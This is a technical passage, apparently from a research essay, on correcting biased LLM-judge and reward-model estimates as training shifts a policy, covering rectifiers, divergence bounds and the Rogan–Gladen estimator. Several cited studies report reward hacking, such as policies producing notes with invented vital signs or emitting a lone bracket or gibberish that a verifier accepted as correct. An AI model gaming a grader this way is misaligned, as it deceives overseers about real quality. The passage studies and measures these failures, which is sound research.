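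In a second experiment, the judge scored medical notes for completeness and overvalued those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that no one had mentioned. Only 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight would include at least one such note about 12% of the time. When Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled base-model notes and trained against the revised judge, the share of such notes rose to 19.8%. Quality, which a stronger language model rated in place of physicians, fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they instead sampled the eight notes to cover what training would favour, the share was 1.0% and quality was 0.658.

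Thin coverage can also cause the overrating itself. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider a reward model fitted to comparisons among three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The best response is compared with the second a thousand times but with the third only once. With probability 0.27, the third response wins that comparison, and the standard fitting method then scores it infinitely far above the best response. The thousand other comparisons do not prevent this, and a policy optimized against the fitted scores converges on the third response, whose true reward is 0.

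## How far off an old correction becomes

Suppose a developer measures the rectifier at checkpoint $a$ and subtracts it at a later checkpoint $t$. The resulting quality estimate is too high, in expectation, by

$$\text{bias} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t[E]-\mathbb{E}_a[E] \;=\; \int_{\lambda_a}^{\lambda_t}\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(E,S)\,d\lambda.$$

The first equality is the earlier identity with an arbitrary starting checkpoint, and it holds for any kind of training. The second comes from the covariance identity and requires an exact tilt. The bias depends only on how far the average error has drifted since labelling, so it can be large even if the judge starts out right on average.

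In the Gaussian example at $\lambda = 2$, the true average quality is 2 and the average proxy score is 4. A rectifier measured on the base policy leaves the estimate at 4, and one measured at $\lambda = 1$ lowers it to 3.

In principle, a developer could calculate the bias of a base-policy rectifier before training, because the one-step version of the covariance identity needs only base-policy outputs. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* to estimate the gain in the reward itself. Their estimates typically stabilized with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, and more slowly for strong tilts. But estimating the growth in error requires a gold label for every sample, and a developer with a few hundred labels in total does not have hundreds for each prompt.

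### Loss of coverage

With 200 labels and an error standard deviation of 1, the half-width of the 95% interval is $1.96/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$. At $\lambda = 2$, the developer reports about $4 \pm 0.14$ with the older rectifier or $3 \pm 0.14$ with the newer one. Even the newer rectifier's interval is centred 14 standard errors above the true value, so it almost certainly excludes that value.

Much smaller drifts also do damage. In the Gaussian example the average error grows one for one with $\lambda$, and the coverage of the 200-label interval falls like this:

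| Increase in λ since labelling | KL from the labelled checkpoint (nats) | Bias | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 48% |
| 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 15% |

Collecting more labels at the old checkpoint makes coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With a bias of 0.1, coverage is 71% with 200 old labels, 19% with 800, and practically zero with 3,200. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) simulated populations that differed in the relation between proxy and label. When they averaged the rectifiers from several labelled populations and applied the result to a new one, coverage also fell as the samples grew.

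An old rectifier doesn't improve comparisons between checkpoints either. If the developer subtracts the same rectifier from every checkpoint's score, it cancels out of every difference, and the estimated gain equals the gain in the raw proxy score. Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the estimate rises by 2 and quality by 1, whichever old rectifier the developer uses. The estimated curve also peaks where the proxy's curve does. In runs like those of Gao and colleagues, where the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall, a carried-over rectifier would not have revealed the turning point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the earlier work's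 assumption that the error is independent of the goal. A developer most needs to detect whether the weak or strong form applies, but the corrected curve looks the same in both cases.

### Labels pooled over several checkpoints

Developers who label a few outputs at each checkpoint may be tempted to pool them all into one rectifier. If a share $w_k$ of the labels comes from checkpoint $k$, the expected bias at checkpoint $t$ is

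$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}_t[E]-\mathbb{E}_k[E]\big).$$

This is a weighted average of the biases that each checkpoint's rectifier would have had on its own. When error grows at a constant rate, the weighted average equals that rate times the average age of the labels.

Suppose the developer takes 40 labels at each of $\lambda = 0$, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The pooled rectifier is 1 in expectation and the estimate at $\lambda = 2$ is 3, the same as if all 200 labels had come from $\lambda = 1$, even though 40 of them came from $\lambda = 2$. If the developer keeps every label from an evenly labelled run, the average label is half as old as the run, and the bias keeps growing. If the developer keeps only the labels from the latest few checkpoints, their average age stays constant, and under steady growth so does the bias.

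### How directed the shift is

Developers usually know roughly how far a policy has moved, because they track its KL divergence. To turn that distance into a bias they also need to know how far the movement was *toward* error. For normal distributions the answer is simple. The drift from the base policy is $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(E,S)$ and the KL divergence is $\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$, and eliminating $\lambda$ gives

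$$\text{drift} \;=\; \mathrm{corr}(E,S)\times \mathrm{sd}(E)\times\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In the running example, the correlation is 0.71, the standard deviation is 1 and the KL divergence at $\lambda = 2$ is 4 nats, so the drift is $0.71 \times 2.83 = 2$. The factor 2.83 is the largest drift any policy can reach with 4 nats, and a policy would reach it by tilting on the error itself instead of the score.

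The same ceiling holds well beyond normal distributions. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives it for rewards, but the argument works for any property of an output, including its proxy error. It starts from a standard inequality, which holds for every positive number $u$ and every policy $\pi$:

$$u\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[E]-\mathbb{E}_0[E]\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}+\log\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{u(E-\mathbb{E}_0[E])}\right].$$

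The error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma$ if the last term is at most $u^2\sigma^2/2$, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing by $u$ and choosing $u=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$ then bounds the drift by $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For tails between those of a normal and an exponential distribution, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

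A developer can use this bound to widen an interval. If the policy has moved 0.01 nats since labelling and the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the bias is at most 0.14. Adding that to the half-width of 0.14 gives an interval of $\pm 0.28$, which still has at least 95% coverage. The bound also gives the smallest movement that could produce a given drift. In the earlier PPI example, the average error rose from 0.10 to 0.19, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, a movement of 0.18 nats is enough to produce that rise.

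Real training may raise the score less efficiently than a tilt does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models for summarization and safety with PPO and with GRPO, a related algorithm. Both achieved only a fraction of the reward gain possible at the same KL divergence, whereas best-of-n came close to the limit. Part of the KL divergence in these runs therefore comes from changes that do little for the score. If those changes are also unrelated to the error, the Gaussian formula overstates the drift. But they could be related to it, and we can't tell from the size of the reward shortfall.

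### Rare large errors and the chi-squared bound

The standard deviation can badly understate $\sigma$ when the proxy has rare, large errors. Suppose a judge is right about 99.9% of base outputs and overrates the remaining 0.1% by a full point. The error's standard deviation is only 0.032. A policy that produces the overrated outputs 10% of the time is just 0.37 nats from the base policy, but its average error is 0.099 higher. With 0.032 as $\sigma$, the KL bound on that increase would be only 0.027. The bound does hold with the correct sub-Gaussian parameter, which is larger, but a developer with 300 base labels would probably see no large errors and could not estimate that parameter.

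If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, no parameter is large enough. Kwa and colleagues construct policies that raise the total probability of errors above a high threshold $t$ to roughly $1/t$. Those outputs have errors of at least $t$, so they add at least about 1 to the average error. The KL divergence is about $1/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ rises.

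If errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, raising the share above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases the average error by about 1.5 and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the share above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand increases the average about as much but requires only 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, the logarithm of the factor by which the share is raised would grow in proportion to $t$, so the required divergence would not shrink.

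Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored highly, to see whether an optimizer could exploit them. The best one was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that producing it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. KL divergence was an effective restraint, at least for the sequences this search could reach.

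The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, is much more sensitive to rare outputs. It is the variance, under the base policy, of the probability ratio $w = \pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$. Since the change in the average of any property is its covariance with $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[E]-\mathbb{E}_0[E] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_0(w,E)\;=\;\mathrm{corr}_0(w,E)\,\sqrt{\chi^2\;\mathrm{Var}_0(E)}.$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so the drift is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(E)}$. This bound assumes nothing about the tail beyond finite variance. In the example of the judge with rare one-point errors, $\chi^2$ is 9.8 and the bound is 0.099, which equals the actual drift. In the heavy-tailed example, the two shifts have $\chi^2$ of about 100 and 10,000, so a limit on $\chi^2$ rules out such shifts even though their KL divergence is small. An output that becomes a thousand times likelier contributes its new probability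 times 1,000 to $\chi^2$, but only its new probability times 6.9 to the KL divergence.

The price is that the bound becomes useless for large but ordinary shifts, as the Gaussian example shows:

| Tilt λ | Actual drift | KL bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 54.6 |

For best-of-n, Mroueh shows that $\chi^2$ is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, so the developer does not have to estimate it. Best-of-10 can therefore raise the average error by at most 2.06 standard deviations. In the Gaussian example, the actual increase is 1.09 standard deviations.

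The chi-squared bound is nearly the tightest possible without further assumptions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any method that chooses responses using an imperfect reward model, there are cases where its responses fall short of a comparison policy's by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared proxy error under the base policy, and $C \ge 16$ is an upper limit on one plus the comparison policy's $\chi^2$.

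Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the same idea into a guarantee about quality. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and gold scores under the base policy, and measure each score's gain in units of its own base standard deviation. Then

$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ in the Gaussian example, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.19, and the true gain is 0.5. By $\lambda = 1$ the guarantee is negative, although the true gain is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalized $\chi^2$ directly during RLHF, using a larger reward model to compute the gold score. The best $\chi^2$ penalty reached a median gold score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. Both penalties prevented most of the damage, and $\chi^2$ did only slightly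 better than KL.

### Treating the drift as random

A bound covers the worst case, which may be far from the typical one. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues instead estimate the typical size of the bias from past experience. They assume that each population, or domain, has its own proxy bias, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\rho$ and variance $\gamma^2$. The procedure has three steps.

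1. In each past domain with gold labels, calculate the proxy estimate minus the gold estimate.
2. Estimate $\rho$ by the average of these differences, and $\gamma^2$ by their variance minus the part that sampling noise explains.
3. In the new domain, subtract $\rho$ from the proxy estimate and report a half-width of $1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2+\gamma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy estimate's own standard error.

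They tested this on toxic comments from 25 online publications, treating each publication in turn as the new domain. The unadjusted proxy interval overlapped the interval from human labels for 64% of publications, and the adjusted one did for 96%. On average, the unadjusted intervals were half as wide as those from human labels, and the adjusted ones were 1.3 times as wide.

Independent draws are plausible for a collection of publications. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) models this kind of randomness by dividing the space of possible data into $m$ equally likely regions and multiplying each region's probability by an independent random weight. Averages from the shifted population are still right in expectation, but noisier than the sample size alone would suggest. If we apply the paper's variance formula to the proxy error, the typical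 drift is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the chi-squared bound, or 1% with 10,000 regions, because most of the random changes cancel. An optimizer's weights all depend on the score, so their effects on the error add up, and the tilt at $\lambda = 1$ in the Gaussian example reaches 40% of the bound.

Successive checkpoints also break the assumption of independent draws, because the bias trends in one direction. Suppose the developer labels 50 outputs at each of $\lambda = 0$, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where the average errors are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The estimates are 0.75 for $\rho$ and about 0.55 for $\gamma$. At $\lambda = 2$ the adjusted interval is $3.25 \pm 1.09$, or 2.16 to 4.34. It is nearly eight times as wide as the original and still excludes the true value of 2.

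More past checkpoints help only a little. With twenty of them, evenly spaced from $\lambda = 0$ to 1.9, the interval at $\lambda = 2$ runs from 1.92 to 4.18 and just includes the true value. At $\lambda = 2.1$ the interval just misses it, and the gap widens as $\lambda$ increases. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend hiding each labelled domain in turn and predicting it from the others, but this check would not reveal the problem. Sampling noise aside, all twenty checkpoints pass, because most have neighbours on both sides and even the last is only one step beyond the rest. The developer, however, always applies the method beyond the labelled range.

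### Extrapolating the trend

One response is to model the trend. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues describe a version of their method that gives recent domains more weight, though they leave gradual drift as an open question. Weighting reduces the lag but cannot remove it, because a weighted average of past biases cannot exceed the largest of them. In the four-checkpoint example, the largest past bias is 1.5 and the current bias is 2.

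Fitting a line through the past biases and extending it removes the lag. In the Gaussian example, the error is exactly linear in $\lambda$, so a line through the four checkpoints predicts a bias of 2 and gives the right estimate on average. The half-width is 0.34, so under these ideal conditions, 200 old labels and a correct trend give about the same precision as 33 new labels.

The developer also has to fit the line against the right measure of progress. If the developer plots the same four biases against KL divergence instead of $\lambda$, the points lie on a curve that flattens out. A straight line through them predicts a bias of 2.66 at $\lambda = 2$, so the quality estimate is 1.34 instead of 2, which is too low rather than too high.

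A more serious danger is that the trend may break. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems using a rule-based answer checker and a small language model that rechecked the answers it rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions as an independent reference. With a backup model they had fine-tuned for the task, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades for about 450 iterations. It then surged, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a lone bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the backup model accepted as a correct answer.

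A line fitted to the first 400 iterations would have been nearly flat and predicted almost no bias. With a different backup model, which returned a verdict without writing any reasoning, the gap stayed below 0.004 for the whole run. Extrapolation would have worked there, but so would the old rectifier. Modelling the trend can therefore help with the gradual drift that comes from noise in the score, but not when the policy finds a new kind of error.

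### When the old rectifier is too large

The bias has the opposite sign whenever the average error falls. The simplest cause is a slope above 1, which occurs when a judge rarely uses the ends of its scale. Suppose the judge's score is always half as far from 0.5 as the true quality is. If true average quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the average proxy score rises only from 0.45 to 0.65, and the average error falls from 0.05 to −0.15. With the old rectifier, the developer estimates average quality at 0.60, which is 0.20 too low.

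A proxy can also reject good work because its form is unfamiliar. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested rule-based checkers that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form. The problem was worse for stronger models, which solved harder questions with more complicated answers. One widely used checker accepted 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a much lower share than for weaker models.

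This kind of underrating grows as quality improves, even if the recognition rate stays the same. Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer and recognizes 92% of correct ones. If the model's accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the checker's average error goes from −3.2 to −6.4 percentage points. The old rectifier still adds only 3.2 points, so the estimated accuracy is 76.8%. If the recognition rate also falls to 86%, the estimate is 72%.

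However, comparing strong and weak models does not show that this happens within a training run. A policy trained against a checker earns reward for writing answers in a form the checker accepts, which should raise the recognition rate. In the run that used only the rule-based checker, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout.

Finally, the developer may retrain the proxy between checkpoints, and then the bias can have either sign. Write $S'$ for the new proxy score and $E' = S' - Y$ for its error. Subtracting the old proxy's rectifier from the new proxy's average gives a bias of

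$$\mathbb{E}_t[E']-\mathbb{E}_a[E] \;=\; \big(\mathbb{E}_t[E']-\mathbb{E}_a[E']\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_a[S'-S].$$

The last term contains no gold scores, so the developer can remove it without new labels by rescoring old outputs with the new proxy. The rescored outputs should exclude any whose labels were used in the retraining. Removing the term leaves the new proxy's own drift.

Retraining may also reduce the error on old outputs while making later drift worse. After fine-tuning, 73% of the answers the backup model accepted were correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%. But wrong answers that opened with a reassuring phrase also passed more often, 35% of the time compared with 21.7% before, and only the fine-tuned version failed during training.

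## Corrections that assume fixed judge error rates

A rectifier can go out of date even when the judge's error rates stay the same. For the checker that accepts 92% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the old rectifier gave an estimate of 76.8% when the true accuracy was 80%. The checker accepted 73.6% of the answers, so the developer could have recovered the true accuracy by dividing 0.736 by 0.92 instead of subtracting the rectifier. This correction reuses the checker's error rates instead of its average error, and it has a general form for any judge that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect".

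### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let $Y = 1$ if graders would mark an output correct and $Y = 0$ if not, and let $S = 1$ if the judge approves it. Two numbers describe the judge's errors:

$$q_1 = \Pr(S=1 \mid Y=1), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(S=0 \mid Y=0).$$

The *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of correct outputs that the judge approves. The *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, approvals come from correct outputs at rate $q_1$ and from wrong ones at rate $1-q_0$, so the judge approves a share

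$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and originally served to estimate how common a disease is from screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's index, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves correct and wrong outputs at the same rate.

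Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, and the judge approves 90% of correct outputs ($q_1 = 0.9$) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones ($q_0 = 0.7$), so $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1 = 0.6$. The judge approves $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$ of all outputs, and the estimator returns $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50$. If accuracy rises to 0.80 and the error rates stay the same, the judge approves 0.78 of outputs and the estimator returns $(0.78 - 0.30)/0.6 = 0.80$ without any new labels.

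*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the estimator because of this property. The paper compares five ways of estimating accuracy by what each assumes stays the same between the labelled data and the new data. The last column of the table below applies them to the rise from 0.50 to 0.80.

| Estimate | What must hold | Result (truth 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Share the judge approves | The judge approves as many outputs as are correct | 0.78 |
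| Average of the old labels | Accuracy has not changed | 0.50 |
| Approved share minus the old rectifier | The average difference between verdict and label has not changed | 0.68 |
| Old accuracy-given-verdict table | Accuracy among approved outputs, and among rejected ones, has not changed | 0.61 |
| Rogan–Gladen with old error rates | Sensitivity and specificity have not changed | 0.80 |

The accuracy-given-verdict table is the gold-given-proxy relation for a judge with two possible scores. In the example, 75% of approved outputs and 12.5% of rejected ones were correct when the developer collected the labels. Applying those rates to the new mix of verdicts gives $0.78 \times 0.75 + 0.22 \times 0.125 = 0.61$. (The raw share comes close by luck: this judge overstates accuracies below 0.75 and understates those above it.)

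The paper also reports a simulation with the same error rates, in which the new data's accuracy stays at 0.5 and the labelled data's accuracy varies from 0.25 to 0.75. Of the five estimators, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. When the labelled data's accuracy is 0.25, for instance, the old rectifier gives 0.40 in expectation instead of 0.5.

The paper supports fixed error rates by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. That keeps the verdict on each output the same, but sensitivity is an average over all the correct outputs a policy produces, and specificity is an average over all the wrong ones. The same judge can therefore have a different sensitivity on a policy that produces different correct outputs.

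### Selection on the verdict

Suppose the outputs in the example are responses to one prompt, and training makes every approved output six times as likely relative to every rejected one. This is exponential tilting with $\lambda = \log 6$. Dividing the new weights by their sum, 4, gives the new shares.

| Outputs | Old share | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 0.45 | 2.70 | 0.6750 |
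| Wrong, approved | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.2250 |
| Correct, rejected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0875 |

The judge now approves 0.90 of the outputs, and true accuracy is 0.6875. Sensitivity has risen to $0.675/0.6875 \approx 0.98$, and specificity has fallen to $0.0875/0.3125 = 0.28$. The three corrections that use old labels and new verdicts give

- **Rogan–Gladen:** $(0.90 + 0.70 - 1)/0.6 = 1.00$
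- **Old rectifier:** $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$
- **Accuracy-given-verdict table:** $0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.125 = 0.6875$

The table is exact, and Rogan–Gladen reports a perfect model when almost a third of the outputs are wrong.

Any selection for approval raises the judge's sensitivity and lowers its specificity, unless they are already 0 or 1, because it increases the odds of approval among both correct and wrong outputs. Here, selection multiplies those odds by six, from 9 to 1 up to 54 to 1 among correct outputs and from 3 to 7 up to 18 to 7 among wrong ones. Even with a factor of two, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.75 when the true accuracy is 0.59.

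Medical statisticians call the same effect *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan, followed by a biopsy for 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The corrected figures for all 500 patients are 57% and 91%. The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy, so that disease is as common among biopsied patients as among others with the same result. The accuracy-given-verdict table relies on the same assumption.

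To see why the three estimates come out in this order, write each as the old accuracy plus a multiple of the rise in approvals:

$$\hat\theta_t = \theta_0 + \text{slope}\times(p_t - p_0).$$

Each method's estimated gain is the rise in the approval rate multiplied by a slope. The slope is $1/J = 1.67$ for Rogan–Gladen and 1 for the rectifier. For the table, it is the difference between accuracy among approved and among rejected outputs, $0.75 - 0.125 = 0.625$. The approval rate rose by 0.30, so the estimated gains are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.1875 respectively. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the table's slope is $\theta(1-\theta)J/[p(1-p)]$, computed from the labelled data. This slope is also the regression slope $b$ of the gold score on the proxy score, which is the fraction of a small gain in proxy score that is real quality.

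The order is the same for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. $1/J$ is above 1 because $J$ is below 1, and the table's slope is below 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities. If accuracy rises for a reason unrelated to the judge's mistakes, those mistakes make approvals rise by less than accuracy does, so the estimator has to enlarge the rise in approvals. If approvals rise because training selected for them, some of the new approvals are mistakes, and the estimator has to shrink the rise. Rogan–Gladen enlarges it in both cases. When training selects for approvals, it therefore overstates accuracy by more than the old rectifier does, even though it is designed to handle changes in accuracy.

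*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states that the rectifier and the table both require accuracy to stay the same. This is right if error rates are fixed, but the table just gave the correct answer after accuracy rose by 0.19. The table works only if training selects outputs by verdict alone. If the mix of outputs *within* each verdict changes, the table fails too.

An approved share above $q_1$ is a sign that the judge's error rates have changed, and checking for it requires no further labels. With fixed error rates, the judge can't approve a larger share of outputs than $q_1$, even if every output is correct. In the example, the approved share has just reached that ceiling of 0.90. If selection multiplies the weight of approved outputs by 20 instead of 6, the judge approves 0.97 of outputs and the formula returns 1.11, which is impossible for a share. But the code published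 with the estimator reduces any value above 1 to 1, so a developer who looks only at the final estimate would miss the problem. An approved share below the ceiling doesn't show that the error rates have stayed fixed.

### Errors that training can and cannot exploit

The worked example assumes that the judge always gives the same output the same verdict, so if it approves a wrong output once, it approves it every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such *systematic* errors from random ones, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Random errors leave the judge's error rates constant throughout training.

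Suppose the judge in the example approves each correct output with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All wrong outputs then have the same chance of approval, so a policy can raise its expected score only by being correct more often. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, write the expected reward as $(1-q_0) + J\,Y$. Optimizing this reward is the same as optimizing correctness with a signal scaled down by $J$. The judge's error rates are the same on new outputs from the trained policy, so Rogan–Gladen is exact however long training lasts.

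Best-of-$n$ needs more care because it selects on the judge's actual verdicts. If a developer keeps only approved outputs, 75% of them are correct, but all their original verdicts are approvals. Rogan–Gladen would estimate their accuracy as 1.17 from those verdicts. If the judge's errors are random, the developer can run it again on the kept outputs. The judge then approves $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$ of them, and the estimator correctly returns 0.75. A second verdict helps little if the judge repeats its mistakes. In Fiedler's experiments, the judge Gemma 4 31B gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs.

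Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding errors to an exact checker. One version never rejected a correct answer, so $q_1$ was 1, but it also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false-positive rate, $1-q_0$, rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and the true reward levelled off below the level reached with the exact checker. With $q_1 = 1$ and nearly every output approved, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the initial error rates gives an accuracy close to 1, whatever the initial specificity was.

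Another version rejected correct answers written in a particular format. The model first learned to avoid the format and then reached a final reward close to that of clean training. Although this did the model little harm, the estimate still becomes too high, because sensitivity rises as the rejected format disappears while the correction still divides by a $J$ based on the old sensitivity.

Developers rarely know how much their judge's error rates have changed. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in the studies they surveyed were measured on fixed sets of outputs, while a judge used in training scores outputs that keep changing.

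### Error rates that differ between models

A judge's error rates can also differ between models that were not trained against it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made easily visible mistakes, such as contradictions, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason coherently from it. The judge's specificity may therefore fall during training simply because the policy becomes more capable.

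Fiedler measured what such differences do to a comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and a judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from labelled Qwen answers only, then used them for both models. On the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

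| Estimate of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The judge approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma. The raw verdicts therefore favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the mistake and gave an interval far from zero. PPI++, with the same total number of labels, gave the correct sign for the gap but overstated its size.

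The doubling follows from the formula. When two models share $q_0$ and $q_1$, the $q_0$ terms cancel when their estimates are subtracted, leaving the difference in approval rates divided by $J$. For Qwen's answers $J$ was 0.38, and $-0.127/0.38$ is about −0.33. Fiedler shows that no estimator that uses shared error rates can avoid this division. If the error rates are the same, a gap in accuracy appears in the verdicts as a gap $J$ times as large, so recovering it means dividing by $J$. PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen when it has to use shared rates.

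Division by $J$ also magnifies any mismatch in the rates. If the true accuracy is $\theta$ and the actual rates exceed the borrowed ones by $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$, Fiedler's formula for the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J},$$

where $J$ comes from the borrowed rates. In the worked example, $\Delta q_1$ is +0.082 and $\Delta q_0$ is −0.42, so the bias is $(0.056 + 0.131)/0.6 = 0.3125$, exactly the gap between 1.00 and 0.6875. Both changes push the estimate up. Differences between unselected models can push it either way, as in biology, where Gemma's lower sensitivity made the estimate of its accuracy far too low.

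### Checking whether the rates have moved

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a shared correction. $J$ should be large enough for each model, because a small $J$ magnifies every error, and the difference in $J$ between the models, $\Delta J$, should be close to zero relative to its uncertainty. Both checks clearly indicated problems in biology, where $J$ for Gemma's answers was only 0.09 and $\Delta J$ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

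Fiedler treats the checks as warnings, not as proof of safety. On the mathematics questions, $J$ was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, so the check did not detect a difference. The shared correction still estimated the gap between the models as −0.089, with an interval from −0.156 to −0.030, when the true gap was +0.003.

For a developer tracking a training run, $\Delta J$ can miss changes in the judge's error rates because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, which selection moves in opposite directions. Take a judge with sensitivity $q_1 = 0.7$ and specificity $q_0 = 0.9$, and a base policy with an accuracy of 0.50. If selection makes approved outputs about 3.86 times as likely relative to rejected ones, the rates become $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. $J$ is 0.6 before and after, so $\Delta J$ is zero, but true accuracy is now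 0.70 and Rogan–Gladen with the old rates gives 1.03. The developer should therefore compare the two rates separately. A milder case occurs in Fiedler's engineering questions, where Mistral Large's specificity was 0.16 lower for Gemma than for Qwen and its sensitivity was 0.06 higher. The interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true gap of +0.012 into +0.208.

All these checks need labelled outputs from the new model, so reusing old error rates saves much less labelling. Fiedler suggests that developers can reuse a calibration once they have established that a judge is stable across a particular set of models, but a training run has no fixed set because each update changes the model.

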